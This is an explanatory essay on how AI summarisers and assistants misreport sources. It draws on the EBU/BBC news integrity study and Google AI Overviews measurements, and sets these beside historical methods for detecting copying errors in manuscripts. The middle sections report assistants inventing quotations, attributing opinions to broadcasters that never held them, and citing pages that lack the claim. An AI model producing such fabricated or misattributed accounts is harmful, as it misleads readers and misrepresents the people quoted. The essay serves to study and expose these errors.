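The reviewers could see the tool's labels before making their own decisions, which may have raised the level of agreement. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports results for a similar tool both with and without this head start. CAT found 75% of the themes that researchers had identified independently, but 90% of the final themes when reviewers started from its list. The two tests used different sets of questions, which may explain some of the difference. To help protect minority views, the tool shuffles the responses before each of several readings, so that none is always in the middle, and searches separately for rare points that could matter to policy.

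Another safeguard is to link each point in a summary to the original comments. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a tool that does this for comments at council meetings. Among 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who agreed that local government hears their voice rose from 28% to 46% after they used the tool. Links let readers check what a summary includes but don't show which comments it leaves out, so people could feel better represented by a summary that omits their view.

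### What would a fair summary include?

Whether leaving out a rare view is unfair depends on how a summary should divide its space. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) describes two common standards. Equal representation gives every group the same amount of space, while proportional representation gives each group the share it had in the original. A summary could also give each distinct argument one place, however many people made it.

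Suppose a 100-member parliament debates Ortega and Lind's cigarette tax. Ten members speak for parties of different sizes, and the summary can be up to 120 words long.

| Argument | Speakers | Members they represent | Equal space per speaker | Space in proportion to support | One place per argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: fewer teenagers will smoke | 4 | 70 | 48 words | 84 words | 40 words |
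| Against: shops near the border will lose trade | 5 | 25 | 60 words | 30 words | 40 words |
| Against: poor smokers who can't quit will pay most | 1 | 5 | 12 words | 6 words | 40 words |

Shortened to a sentence each, the three summaries might read as follows.

| Standard | Summary | What a reader might wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space per speaker | Four speakers said the tax would cut teenage smoking, five feared for border shops, and one said poor smokers would pay most. | Parliament will narrowly reject the tax. |
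| Space in proportion to support | Most members backed the tax because it would cut teenage smoking, though some feared for border shops. | Nobody mentioned the effect on the poor. |
| One place per argument | Supporters said the tax would cut teenage smoking; critics said it would hurt border shops and cost poor smokers most. | The two sides had similar support. |

Every sentence here is accurate. Equal space is useful to voters who want to know what their own representative said, but it rewards a party that sends five people to make the same point. (If every speaker represented the same number of members, the first two standards would divide the space identically.)

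Giving each argument space in proportion to its support gives readers the best idea of how a vote will go, but popular arguments can crowd out the rest. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses a rule for choosing a few opinions so that each represents about the same number of people, and notes that some of the chosen opinions may be redundant. If the cigarette tax summary had room for four opinions, this rule would probably choose three about teenage smoking and one about shops.

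Listing each argument once suits readers who have to make a decision, because they need to hear a reason only once. The Department for Transport similarly says that a more common theme in a consultation is not necessarily more important to a policy decision. But it is hard to decide which arguments are distinct and relevant. In the Canadian consultation, some respondents wanted the humanities to replace training in AI. The official summary said that people had "emphasized" critical thinking "over narrow technical training", which merges the call to replace AI training with a milder argument.

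Fairness can be required of each summary or only of the average across many. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) proposes coverage parity, under which no group should be consistently over- or under-represented across a whole collection. A system could pass this test by giving a party too much space in one summary and none in the next. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) therefore also uses a measure that checks each summary separately, which matters more to someone who reads only one.

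None of these standards gives weight to when a person spoke, so the order effect in the parliamentary summaries is unfair under all of them. The lower scores for unusual opinions are harder to judge, because a standard based on support would give those opinions little space anyway.

For a short public summary, the best default is to give each distinct argument one place and state how many people supported it. The cigarette tax summary could say that four speakers representing 70 members expected less teenage smoking, five speakers representing 25 members feared harm to border shops, and one speaker representing five members thought poor smokers would pay most. This would prevent all three mistaken beliefs in the table. Software could build such a summary from the separate speech summaries in the parliamentary study, if it kept each speaker's name with their arguments. A public consultation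 summary would also need a warning that respondents chose to take part and may not be typical of the wider public.

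## How often do AI products misreport and misquote their sources?

Most of the studies described so far gave a model a text and asked for a summary or a rewrite. Products such as ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews also search the web, choose which pages to use, and add links and quotations to their answers. Errors can occur at any of these steps, and a link or quotation marks make them more convincing.

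### The EBU and BBC study

The fullest evidence on news comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

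Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. On each criterion, they rated an answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

In the study, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The table gives the results for each criterion, and its last column is calculated from the study's counts.

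| Criterion | Answers rated | Significant issues | Significant or some issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 2,709 | 31% | 56% |
| Facts, apart from quotations | 2,709 | 17% | 48% |
| Context | 2,709 | 14% | 45% |
| Direct quotations | 1,053 | 12% | 40% |
| Telling opinion from fact | 2,709 | 6% | 24% |
| Opinions added in the broadcaster's name | 2,221 | 6% | 20% |

The quotation figures cover only answers that contained a quotation, and the last row covers only answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's material. The study's headline figure for accuracy, 20%, combines facts and quotations.

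### What the 45% includes

The EBU announced these results in a press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), whose full title puts the rate at 45%. This overstates what the study found, because the 45% includes answers that don't necessarily misstate anyone's views. Examples are an answer that is entirely correct but has no links, and one that names the previous pope because its information is out of date.

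Gemini also raises the average a great deal. Without it, the overall figure would be about 34%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The difference came from sourcing, where Gemini had significant issues in 72% of its answers. It did slightly better than the others on facts other than quotations, with significant issues in 14%.

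Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it used phrases like "according to RTVE" but linked to another publisher or gave no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU and BBC suspect this happened because each question opened by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources. Few people word their questions that way, so Gemini's rate for ordinary users may have been lower.

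Fifteen percent of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's material seriously misrepresented it, through a factual error or a misquotation. For example, ChatGPT wrote that the European Union had "repeatedly raised concerns" about the rule of law in Hungary, but the article it cited, from the Swiss broadcaster SRF, said that the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary.

Another answer gave correct numbers but left out one needed to interpret them. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to its source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

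The raters had a stake in the results. The broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names protects against favouring one company over another, but not against harshness towards all of them. But a broadcaster is well placed to notice when an answer credits it with something it never published. Each broadcaster's project team also checked that the evidence supported every significant issue its journalists had recorded, which could remove false alarms but would not find errors the journalists had missed.

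The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Assistants may be worse in some languages, but the EBU and BBC acknowledge that some of the variation probably comes from journalists applying the scale differently. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of errors assistants make than of exactly how often they make them in any one country.

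### Misquotations and misplaced opinions

Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 128 had a significant problem with it. That is 12% of the answers with quotations and 5% of all answers. The rate was 20% for Gemini, 11% for both ChatGPT and Perplexity, and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often.

Some of these problems were more harmful than others. When refuse collectors in Birmingham went on strike, their union leader Sharon Graham said that members could not afford "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation". A careful editor would correct this, but it might pass the *Masson* test, under which an altered quotation is false only if the meaning materially changes. In another case, the European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", and Perplexity misquoted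 this as "remain unmet". That would probably fail the test, because it replaces a refusal to negotiate the criteria with a judgement that Türkiye has not met them.

Assistants had significant problems distinguishing opinion from fact in 6% of answers, with little difference between products. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide that classifies the errors, separates opinions given without attribution from opinions attributed to someone else. The table below gives examples of both and of other errors that misstate a position.

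| Error | What the assistant wrote | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | Gemini: people describe Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" | The cited page does not contain the phrase. |
| Wrong speaker | ChatGPT: Zelensky called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair" | His economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, said it. |
| Opinion presented as fact | Copilot: NATO membership gives "the best security guarantees in modern history" | This was the view of a Czech politician in an interview. |
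| Opinion given to the reporter | Gemini: "critics, including SVT" say that Orbán has undermined democracy | SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, had not criticised him. |
| Unsupported attribution | Perplexity: the German news site Tagesschau calls Orbán's rule "authoritarian and illiberal" | The cited article does not say this. |
| Silence treated as denial | Perplexity: "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute" | Perplexity had found nothing on the subject on this Georgian site. |

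News is especially prone to the fourth error because reporters spend much of their time describing views they don't hold. The error can seriously harm a broadcaster with a duty to be impartial, because a reader who believes that SVT campaigns against Orbán may stop trusting its reports about him.

The toolkit also lists 14 kinds of sourcing error in five groups. An assistant may give no source for an important claim, or choose an unsuitable one, such as a satirical column or a news story from 2006. It may cite a page that does not contain the claim. It may link to a paywalled page or one that never existed. It may also misdescribe its own sources, for instance by saying that a broadcaster has not covered a story when it has. Citing a page that lacks the claim, or wrongly naming an organisation as the source, attributes a position to someone who did not take it. Most of the other errors only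 make misstatements harder to detect.

### How can a summary quote words that nobody said?

Because a language model writes quotations word by word, like the rest of its output, it can get them wrong even when it has the source. The next word of the real quotation usually gets a high probability, but words with similar meanings get some probability too. Suppose that each word of a 20-word quotation has a 99% chance of coming out exactly right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole quotation is right is then:

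0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one in five passages in quotation marks would contain a changed word. The 99% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why long quotations are more likely to contain an error than short ones. Graham's altered words fit this explanation well, since "savage" became "drastic" and "cuts" became "reductions".

AI products can also put a reporter's words inside a quotation from someone else. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, said of American tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only that word. ChatGPT quoted him as calling the tariffs a "stupid trade war". The Canadian journalist who rated the answer thought these reports had probably caused the error.

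Sometimes the model has no suitable quotation to copy, perhaps because it couldn't open the article or the article doesn't quote anyone. If the user has asked for quotations, or the model has already written a heading for them, it is still most likely to write a quotation next. In its answer about the Birmingham strike, Perplexity put two quotations under the heading "Key Quotes". One was the altered remark by Graham, and the other was a statement attributed to the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere. A model asked to summarise Ortega and Lind's paper for a newspaper could likewise write, "'Adults will simply pay more,' said Lind," because news stories often contain such lines.

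Training may encourage these errors. The EBU and BBC cite researchers at OpenAI, who argue that training and testing reward models for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty. In the EBU and BBC study, assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in an earlier BBC test. Assistants that refuse so rarely will sometimes answer without the information they need.

### A book with 26 faulty quotations

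Invented quotations can survive professional editing. In May 2026, a week after the publication of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 faulty quotations, including one attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she never said.

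Rosenbaum says he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language, as the acknowledgements disclosed. The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He and his editors caught the obvious errors, such as dead links and quotations without a source, but missed some that read smoothly. He accepts responsibility for the ones they missed.

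He says AI "fixed" some of the quotations while he was editing. This is plausible, because a model asked to polish a passage may change quoted words along with the rest. It explains altered quotations better than wholly invented ones, which could have come from the research summaries instead. Editors reading for sense and style would have had little reason to question a fluent quotation of either kind. Searching each source for the exact words would have been more reliable.

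In the same essay, Rosenbaum also asks ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth, and he prints the reply with the credit "ChatGPT, OpenAI". A reader could easily mistake the reply for a company statement, but a chatbot's answers about its maker are generated text like any other.

The case gives no error rate, because 26 is a count, not a share of the book's quotations. It also may not be typical, since the book became news because its errors were so embarrassing. But it shows that someone who knows about invented quotations and is writing a book on the subject can still publish them.

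### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results and link to the pages they draw on. Petrova (2026) reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* that about one claim in nine lacked support in the cited sources. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States over 40 days from 13 March 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. An AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into single claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages that its overview cited.

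| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to the 11% in the news reports. Only 2.7% of claims contradicted a cited page. One overview said that NASA's Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, while its source said that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A claim that the sources omit may well be true. One overview's claim that Coachella tickets were on sale at AXS counted as unsupported because none of its sources mentioned AXS. Such a claim still misleads readers about where the information came from, but it doesn't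 contradict what a source said.

The 11% is probably too high an estimate of Google's errors. The software did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is very generous to Google, so the true figure is probably in between. Weather overviews also showed live readings that had changed by the time the software saved the cited page.

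Other choices make the figure too low as a measure of faithfulness. Xu and colleagues count "vague" claims, which are more specific than their source, as supported. In their example, an overview gave an end time of about 10:30 p.m. for the 2026 Oscars, based on a page about the 2025 ceremony. Anyone checking for overstatement would count this as an error. They also counted a claim as supported if any cited page supported it, even if the overview credited a different page.

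Two people checked 100 of Grok's labels, 20 of each kind, and disagreed with two. They found no errors among the 20 "omitted" labels, but because the sample is small, up to 15% of such labels could be wrong. This check makes the measure more trustworthy than an AI judge's unchecked verdicts.

The average overview contained about 13 claims, and 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. Overviews about health and politics did better than most, with about 5% and 6% of their claims unsupported. The credibility of the cited websites was almost unrelated to whether the claims were supported (a correlation of 0.045), so citing more credible websites would not be enough to fix the problem.

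Over half of the searches were about sport, and the researchers did not count claims about people's views separately. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often overviews misstate someone's opinion.

### Do these rates apply to current products?

AI companies replace their models faster than researchers can test them. In the EBU and BBC study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but OpenAI had already made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT by the time the results came out. The study's percentages describe products from mid-2025, and Xu and colleagues' percentages describe AI Overviews in spring 2026.

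The BBC first tested the same four assistants in December 2024 and published the results the following February. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reported significant issues in more than 60% of Gemini's answers and just over 40% of Perplexity's. The figure across all four assistants was 51%, and it fell to 37% when the BBC's journalists rated answers again in 2025. Significant problems with telling opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but a difference of that size could be chance, because the two rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers.

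Some of the improvement may have come from easier questions. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant fixing the questions further in advance, so the second round was less likely to include breaking stories, which assistants handle badly. The switch from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round to free ones in the second probably made the improvement smaller. Even so, the results improved, which weakens the objection that free versions made AI look worse than it is, although nobody compared free and paid versions on the same questions.

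The two rounds can't show whether quotations improved, because they measured different things. According to Nieman Lab, the first round found that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. The 12% in the second round is a share of answers, each of which may contain several quotations. If 13% of quotations are faulty and an answer contains three, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.87³, or about 34%. The second round also counted only significant problems in its 12%.

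A newer model can be more accurate than its predecessor while its cited sources support its answers less well. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an analysis that the AI company Oumi did for *The New York Times*, covering 4,326 searches. AI Overviews answered 85% of the questions correctly with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi also says that about half of the overviews contained facts that the cited sources did not support, which is close to the 58% in the study by Xu and colleagues.

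Google told The Deep View, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), that the analysis had "serious holes". It objected that some of the test's answers were wrong, that one AI model had graded another, and that the questions weren't ones people search for. These are good reasons to doubt the exact rates but weaker reasons to doubt the direction of the change, because both versions were given the same test. A grader could still treat longer or differently worded answers more harshly. A better score for factual accuracy is therefore not evidence that a new model reports its sources more faithfully.

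## How were manuscripts corrupted, and what kept copies true?

People misstated authors long before software existed, often while only trying to copy them. Until printing spread through Europe in the later fifteenth century, books there were copied by hand. Each copy repeated the errors of the one before it and usually added some. Scholars call any departure from what the author wrote a corruption.

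### How copying fails

The Latinist James Willis says in *The Science of Blunders* (1994) that most copyists read whole words, not letters. The Latin words they confused most often were *voluntas* (will) and *voluptas* (pleasure), although n and p look nothing alike. Copyists also tended to replace rare words with common ones, much as a language model tends to produce likely words. Willis thinks the worst copyists were those who knew a little Latin, because those who knew none copied letter by letter and those who were fluent noticed nonsense.

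Memory and habit caused other slips. The poet Tibullus told his girlfriend that he would love (*amem*) to live with her, and a copyist, presumably a monk, wrote *amen* instead. A copyist's eye could also jump from a word to its next occurrence. The manuscripts of Euripides's play *Helen* lost a line because it began with the same word as the line before. Editors could restore it only because the comic playwright Aristophanes had put it in a parody.

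Copyists who tried to repair an error could make it harder to find. In an example Willis invented, an author writes that Sir Jasper lashed his beast, a sleepy copyist writes "breast", and a more intelligent one notices the mistake and changes the word to "horse". In a real case, a list of four cities in a Latin textbook by Martianus Capella lost two of its names, and later copyists changed "four" to "two". Marginal notes also caused errors. A helpful reader might write the everyday word *calor* beside the rarer *tepor* (both mean warmth), and the next copyist would take it for a correction.

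Some changes were deliberate. The classics blog Kiwi Hellenist describes a prudish scribe who cut a chapter of Herodotus, which is missing from three manuscripts. A Christian also added or altered a passage about Jesus in the work of the Jewish historian Josephus, and every surviving copy contains the change.

Fragments of ancient books found in Egypt show how much damage built up in later copies. The blog Kiwi Hellenist compares a third-century scrap of the satirist Lucian with the medieval text and finds only one difference beyond spelling, in the tense of a verb. In parts of 17 lines of love poetry, the medieval text has two clear errors, one of which changes a wish to see a woman again into looking away from her. A day after posting these comparisons, the blog's author admitted having "greatly overstated" the case for accurate copying, since texts of Athenian drama, for example, are much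 further from their originals.

### Reconstructing a family tree

When the original no longer exists, editors use shared errors to work out how the surviving copies are related. If two copies contain the same error, and two people would be unlikely to make it separately, both copies probably descend from an earlier one that contained it. Shared correct wording doesn't help, because every copy could have inherited it from the author. Suppose that Ortega and Lind's sentence about the cigarette tax survived only in four handwritten copies.

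| Copy | Text |
|---|---|
| A | In our sample the tax probably reduced teenage smoking; we doubt it would work on addicts. |
| B | In our survey the tax reduced teenage smoking; we doubt it would work on adults. |
| C | In our sample the tax reduced teenage spending; we doubt it would work on adults. |
| D | In our sample the tax reduced teenage spending; we think it would work on adults. |

D has both of C's errors ("spending" and the missing "probably") and adds one of its own, so its scribe probably copied C. An editor can then ignore D. B and C both lack "probably", which points to a common ancestor that had already lost it. Neither can be that ancestor, because each contains an error that the other lacks. The ancestor must be a lost copy, X:

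original → A

original → X → B

original → X → C → D

A and C agree on "sample", and A and B agree on "smoking", so the original had both words. Three of the four copies omit "probably", but all three derive from X, so they count as one witness against A. The editor therefore has to judge which change is more likely. A scribe drops "probably" more easily than he adds it, and "adults" contrasts better with teenagers than "addicts" does. The restored sentence is the one the economists wrote, although none of the four copies has it.

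This reasoning is partly circular. If A's scribe had added "probably", its absence from B and C would not be an error and would not connect them. *A Brief History of Textual Scholarship*, a set of lecture slides, cites Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century pioneer of the method, advising editors to tread this circle "deftly and warily". When a tree splits into two branches, as here, the editor has to settle every disagreement between them by their own judgement. Joseph Bédier distrusted such trees and preferred to print the best single copy with light corrections.

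Scribes also compared manuscripts and wrote readings from one into the margins of another, so the next copy descended from both. Willis therefore thinks that most family trees of manuscripts show general resemblance, not exact descent. Choosing the reading found in the most copies is no more reliable. Of about 250 manuscripts of Martianus Capella, he found only six or seven free of deliberate changes, because schoolmasters had kept tidying the text for their pupils.

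### Actors and the official copies at Athens

Ancient scholars often blamed actors for errors in Athenian tragedies. Playwrights at first directed their own plays, so they controlled the words. From 386 BC, on the actors' initiative, the city's main drama festival also included old plays, whose authors could no longer object. Finglass (2015), in *Reperformances and the Transmission of Texts*, collects eleven ancient notes in which scholars accuse or suspect actors of changing a text, and considers most of them guesses. In one, a scholar accuses actors of moving a line of Euripides's *Medea* to a place where it makes no sense. Actors would have noticed that mistake in rehearsal, but a scribe looking at the wrong column could easily have made it.

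Even so, other evidence makes interference likely. Aristotle reports that the star actor Theodorus insisted on speaking first. Many plays open with a minor character, so somebody must have rewritten their openings for him.

In the 330s BC the Athenian statesman Lycurgus had a law passed requiring the city to have the tragedies of Aeschylus, Sophocles and Euripides copied at its own expense and to keep the copies. On the usual reading of the law, the city's secretary read them out to the actors, who were forbidden to depart from them. This would make the official text a reference copy, an agreed version against which others are checked.

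In *An Act of Cultural Restoration*, Bollack (1994) points out that the ban depends on a word that editors have added to the Greek. Without it, the sentence says only that performing the plays was not possible, or not allowed. Scholars since the Renaissance have variously imagined that the secretary taught the actors their lines, gave public readings in their place, or followed the performance with a book. Bollack thinks the secretary added stage directions from the actors' scripts to texts made for readers, and that the law had nothing to do with corruption. Finglass replies, in effect, that such a rule makes sense only if actors were using different texts and people saw this as a problem.

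No record shows the secretary correcting an actor. The official copies also came about a century too late for many of the plays, and Finglass sees no reason to think that whoever acquired them chose carefully. At best, those copies could have stopped further changes.

Athens may then have lost them. Galen, a Greek doctor who lived some four centuries later, says that King Ptolemy of Egypt borrowed the city's books of the three tragedians and left fifteen talents of silver as security. Ptolemy had the books copied on the finest papyrus, kept the originals, sent back the copies and let Athens keep the silver. Sententiae Antiquae's *Keep the Silver* (2019) translates Galen's term for the originals as "official copies", but the Greek means only "books", so the link with Lycurgus is a plausible guess.

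Historians also disagree about how many of the actors' changes reached modern editions. Hamilton (1974), in *Objective Evidence for Actors' Interpolations in Greek Tragedy*, argues that few did, because the surviving texts descend mainly from booksellers' copies. Finglass thinks the script of a popular revival could have entered the book trade with new speeches or a new ending, which nobody today could detect if the new lines were good enough.

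### Galen's list of his own books

Galen had trouble with his own works too. In the booksellers' quarter of Rome, he watched two men argue over a book labelled "Galen the doctor". One had bought it as genuine. The other, a well-educated man, read two lines, said the language was not Galen's, and tore off the label. Galen tells this story at the start of *On My Own Books*, which Pearse (2009) quotes at length in *The pain of being Galen; plagiarism in the ancient world*.

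Galen says he was partly responsible. He had given untitled lecture notes to friends and pupils without keeping copies of them all. When some recipients died, their heirs passed the notes off as their own. Other people took the notes abroad and altered them. Later owners restored Galen's name, noticed that their copies disagreed, and sent them to him to correct. He gave the corrected notes titles ending in "for beginners", so that nobody would mistake them for his full views, and wrote a catalogue describing each of his genuine works.

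Here the author did the checking himself, apparently at his own expense, and any reader could then compare a title with his list. In this century, when a manuscript in Thessaloniki turned out to contain *On Avoiding Distress*, an essay long thought lost, scholars could still match the essay to an entry on the list.

But a list of titles cannot stop copyists from changing the text of the books. In *Scribes removing paganism from Galen's “On my own opinions”?*, Pearse raises the possibility that copyists cut Galen's remarks about the gods from another genuine work. Scholars can investigate this because the passages survive independently of the Greek in medieval Latin and Hebrew versions made from lost Arabic translations.

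### Origen, Rufinus and Jerome

The third-century theologian Origen complained that an opponent had falsified the record of their debate. The opponent obtained notes that people had taken as the two men argued, added and deleted what he liked, and published the result as Origen's work. Christians in Palestine sent a man to Athens to ask Origen for an authentic copy, which Origen had never reread and could hardly find. When Origen confronted the opponent, the opponent answered that he had wanted to "improve that treatise". A second opponent circulated a text that was partly Origen's and partly invented. Origen challenged him before witnesses to produce the book so that they could judge its style, but the opponent did not dare.

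The letter survives in Rufinus's *Epilogue to Pamphilus the Martyr's Apology for Origen*, written in 397. Rufinus, who translated Greek theology into Latin, used it to argue that heretics had inserted the unorthodox passages in Origen's other books as well. Those books contradicted themselves, sometimes in successive sentences, and he reasoned that such a learned man would not have done this. Rufinus also saw that Origen's own remedies no longer worked, because "the dead can refute no accusations".

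He applied this theory when he translated Origen's *On First Principles*. In his *Preface to the Translations of Origen's Books Peri Archon*, he says he left out passages that conflicted with what Origen wrote elsewhere about the Trinity, or rewrote them to agree. He also expanded obscure passages with material from Origen's other books. He then orders future copyists, on pain of eternal fire, to compare their copies with his "letter for letter", which, if they obeyed, would have preserved his own changes too.

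In *Letter LXXXIII*, Pammachius and Oceanus, two readers in Rome, told the scholar Jerome that they suspected Rufinus of removing passages to make Origen look orthodox, and they asked for a literal version. Jerome, once Rufinus's friend, checked the translation against the Greek. In his *Apology Against Rufinus*, he also objected to how Rufinus had used Origen's letter. Rufinus had cut an earlier part, in which Origen attacked the bishops who condemned him, and this made a complaint about one debate seem to be the purpose of the whole letter. According to Jerome, Origen never said that anyone had falsified his other books.

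Rufinus had supported his theory with stories of similar frauds. In one, enemies secretly altered a book by Bishop Hilary, and a council excommunicated him for its contents. Jerome asked which city the council had met in, which bishops had signed the sentence and who had been consul that year. In another story, a man who disliked a disputed phrase in a manuscript of Athanasius erased it and wrote the same words back in, so that the genuine reading looked like a forgery. True or not, the story shows that people already knew signs of tampering could be faked.

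As a checker, Jerome had his own reputation to defend, because Rufinus's preface had correctly pointed out that Jerome had also removed awkward passages when translating Origen. His only support came from friends who asked for the work, not from any institution. Pammachius was so shocked by the literal version that he locked it in his desk, as Jerome recalls in *Letter CXXIV. To Avitus*. Another man borrowed it and had a hasty, inaccurate copy made.

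Jerome's translation was more faithful, but too few people copied it, and only extracts survive. Most of the Greek is also lost. The only complete text of *On First Principles* is Rufinus's version, and scholars still disagree about how far to trust it.

### The Masoretes' counts

The Masoretes, Jewish scholars active from about the seventh century to the tenth, developed a way to detect copying errors in the Hebrew Bible. Hebrew writing mostly records consonants. They added signs for vowels and chanting, and filled the margins with notes on how often particular words and spellings occur. One common note marks a form that appears nowhere else, as a warning to scribes not to replace it with a more familiar word, the kind of slip that Willis found most common. Scribes could also use totals at the end of a book, such as 1,534 verses for Genesis, to find out whether a passage was missing.

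They also kept correction separate from copying. Where tradition required readers to say a different word from the written one, the scribe left the written word in the text and put the spoken one in the margin, so later readers could see both.

The Leningrad Codex of about 1008, the oldest complete Hebrew Bible, records that Samuel ben Jacob wrote it in Cairo for a private buyer and corrected it from books prepared by Aaron ben Asher, the most respected of the Masoretes. In the twelfth century the philosopher Maimonides complained that the scrolls he saw differed in where paragraphs began. He relied on a codex that Ben Asher had corrected, which others had long used to check their copies.

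Much older evidence confirms that the consonants changed little. A burnt scroll of Leviticus from En-Gedi, which researchers read in 2015 and 2016 by scanning it without unrolling it, agrees with the medieval consonants wherever it is legible. The scroll is centuries older than the Masoretes, so the text was already stable when they inherited it. Other ancient scrolls differ more from the medieval text. Some historians think that scribes at the Jerusalem Temple deliberately promoted one version, while others think it prevailed because the group that used it survived the wars with Rome.

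A count misses errors that cancel out, and it is useless if scribes don't check their copies against it. The Talmud names the middle letter of the Torah, but in today's text that letter is nearly 5,000 places from the middle. Scribes also copied marginal notes from one manuscript into another without checking them, so some notes in the Leningrad Codex contradict the words beside them. Others wrote the notes in the shapes of animals and plants, which made them attractive but very hard to use.

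### Textbooks rented in pieces

Medieval universities needed many copies of the same textbooks. From the thirteenth century, booksellers in Paris, Bologna and elsewhere kept an exemplar, or model copy, in unbound sections, each called a *pecia* (piece). A student or hired scribe rented one section, copied it and exchanged it for the next, so many people could copy a book at once. They all worked from the exemplar instead of from each other's copies.

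People who made copies paid rents set by the university to use the exemplars. At Bologna, six elected inspectors checked the exemplars, and a bookseller could be fined for a faulty one. In Paris, booksellers swore to keep correct exemplars, but the surviving official lists mainly record the number of sections and the price. Historians disagree about whether anyone there regularly checked the wording.

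Section numbers in the margins of surviving manuscripts prove that the system was widely used, but they are much weaker evidence that it was accurate. Parts of Thomas Aquinas's work survive in his own, nearly illegible handwriting, and his editors have found that university exemplars already contained errors, which spread to every copy made from them. Booksellers also replaced worn-out sections one at a time, so a single manuscript could follow a good exemplar in one chapter and a bad one in the next. This complicates any family tree drawn for the whole book.

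### Chains of transmitters in Islamic scholarship

Muslim scholars checked the people who passed on a text as well as the text itself. A hadith, a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did, begins with the chain of people who passed it on, going back to a witness. The ninth-century collector Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj quotes an earlier scholar as saying that nobody asked for these names until civil war divided the community. Critics then compiled biographical dictionaries that recorded when each transmitter lived, where he had travelled and how good his memory was. They could reject a chain if two neighbouring transmitters had never met, and they could compare several pupils' versions of one teacher's report.

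Scholars later applied similar methods to whole books. A pupil read the text aloud before someone authorised to teach it, while the others followed in their own copies. A certificate of hearing, written in the manuscript, recorded the teacher, the reader, the listeners, the date and the place, and often who had missed part of the reading. The thirteenth-century scholar Ibn al-Salah passed on advice to draw a circle after each hadith and put a dot in it only after comparing that passage with the original. The dots showed readers how far the checking had got.

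Students put in much of the time and travel required, and religious endowments paid some of the teachers. Ibn al-Salah reports that scholars disagreed about whether to accept texts from a man who charged for teaching them, since the fee gave him a reason to claim he had heard more than he had.

Thousands of surviving certificates show that the readings took place, but not that everyone listened. Families took small children to hear elderly teachers, because a child who lived long enough could offer pupils a very short chain of transmission. By custom, the certificates recorded children under about five as having "attended" rather than "heard".

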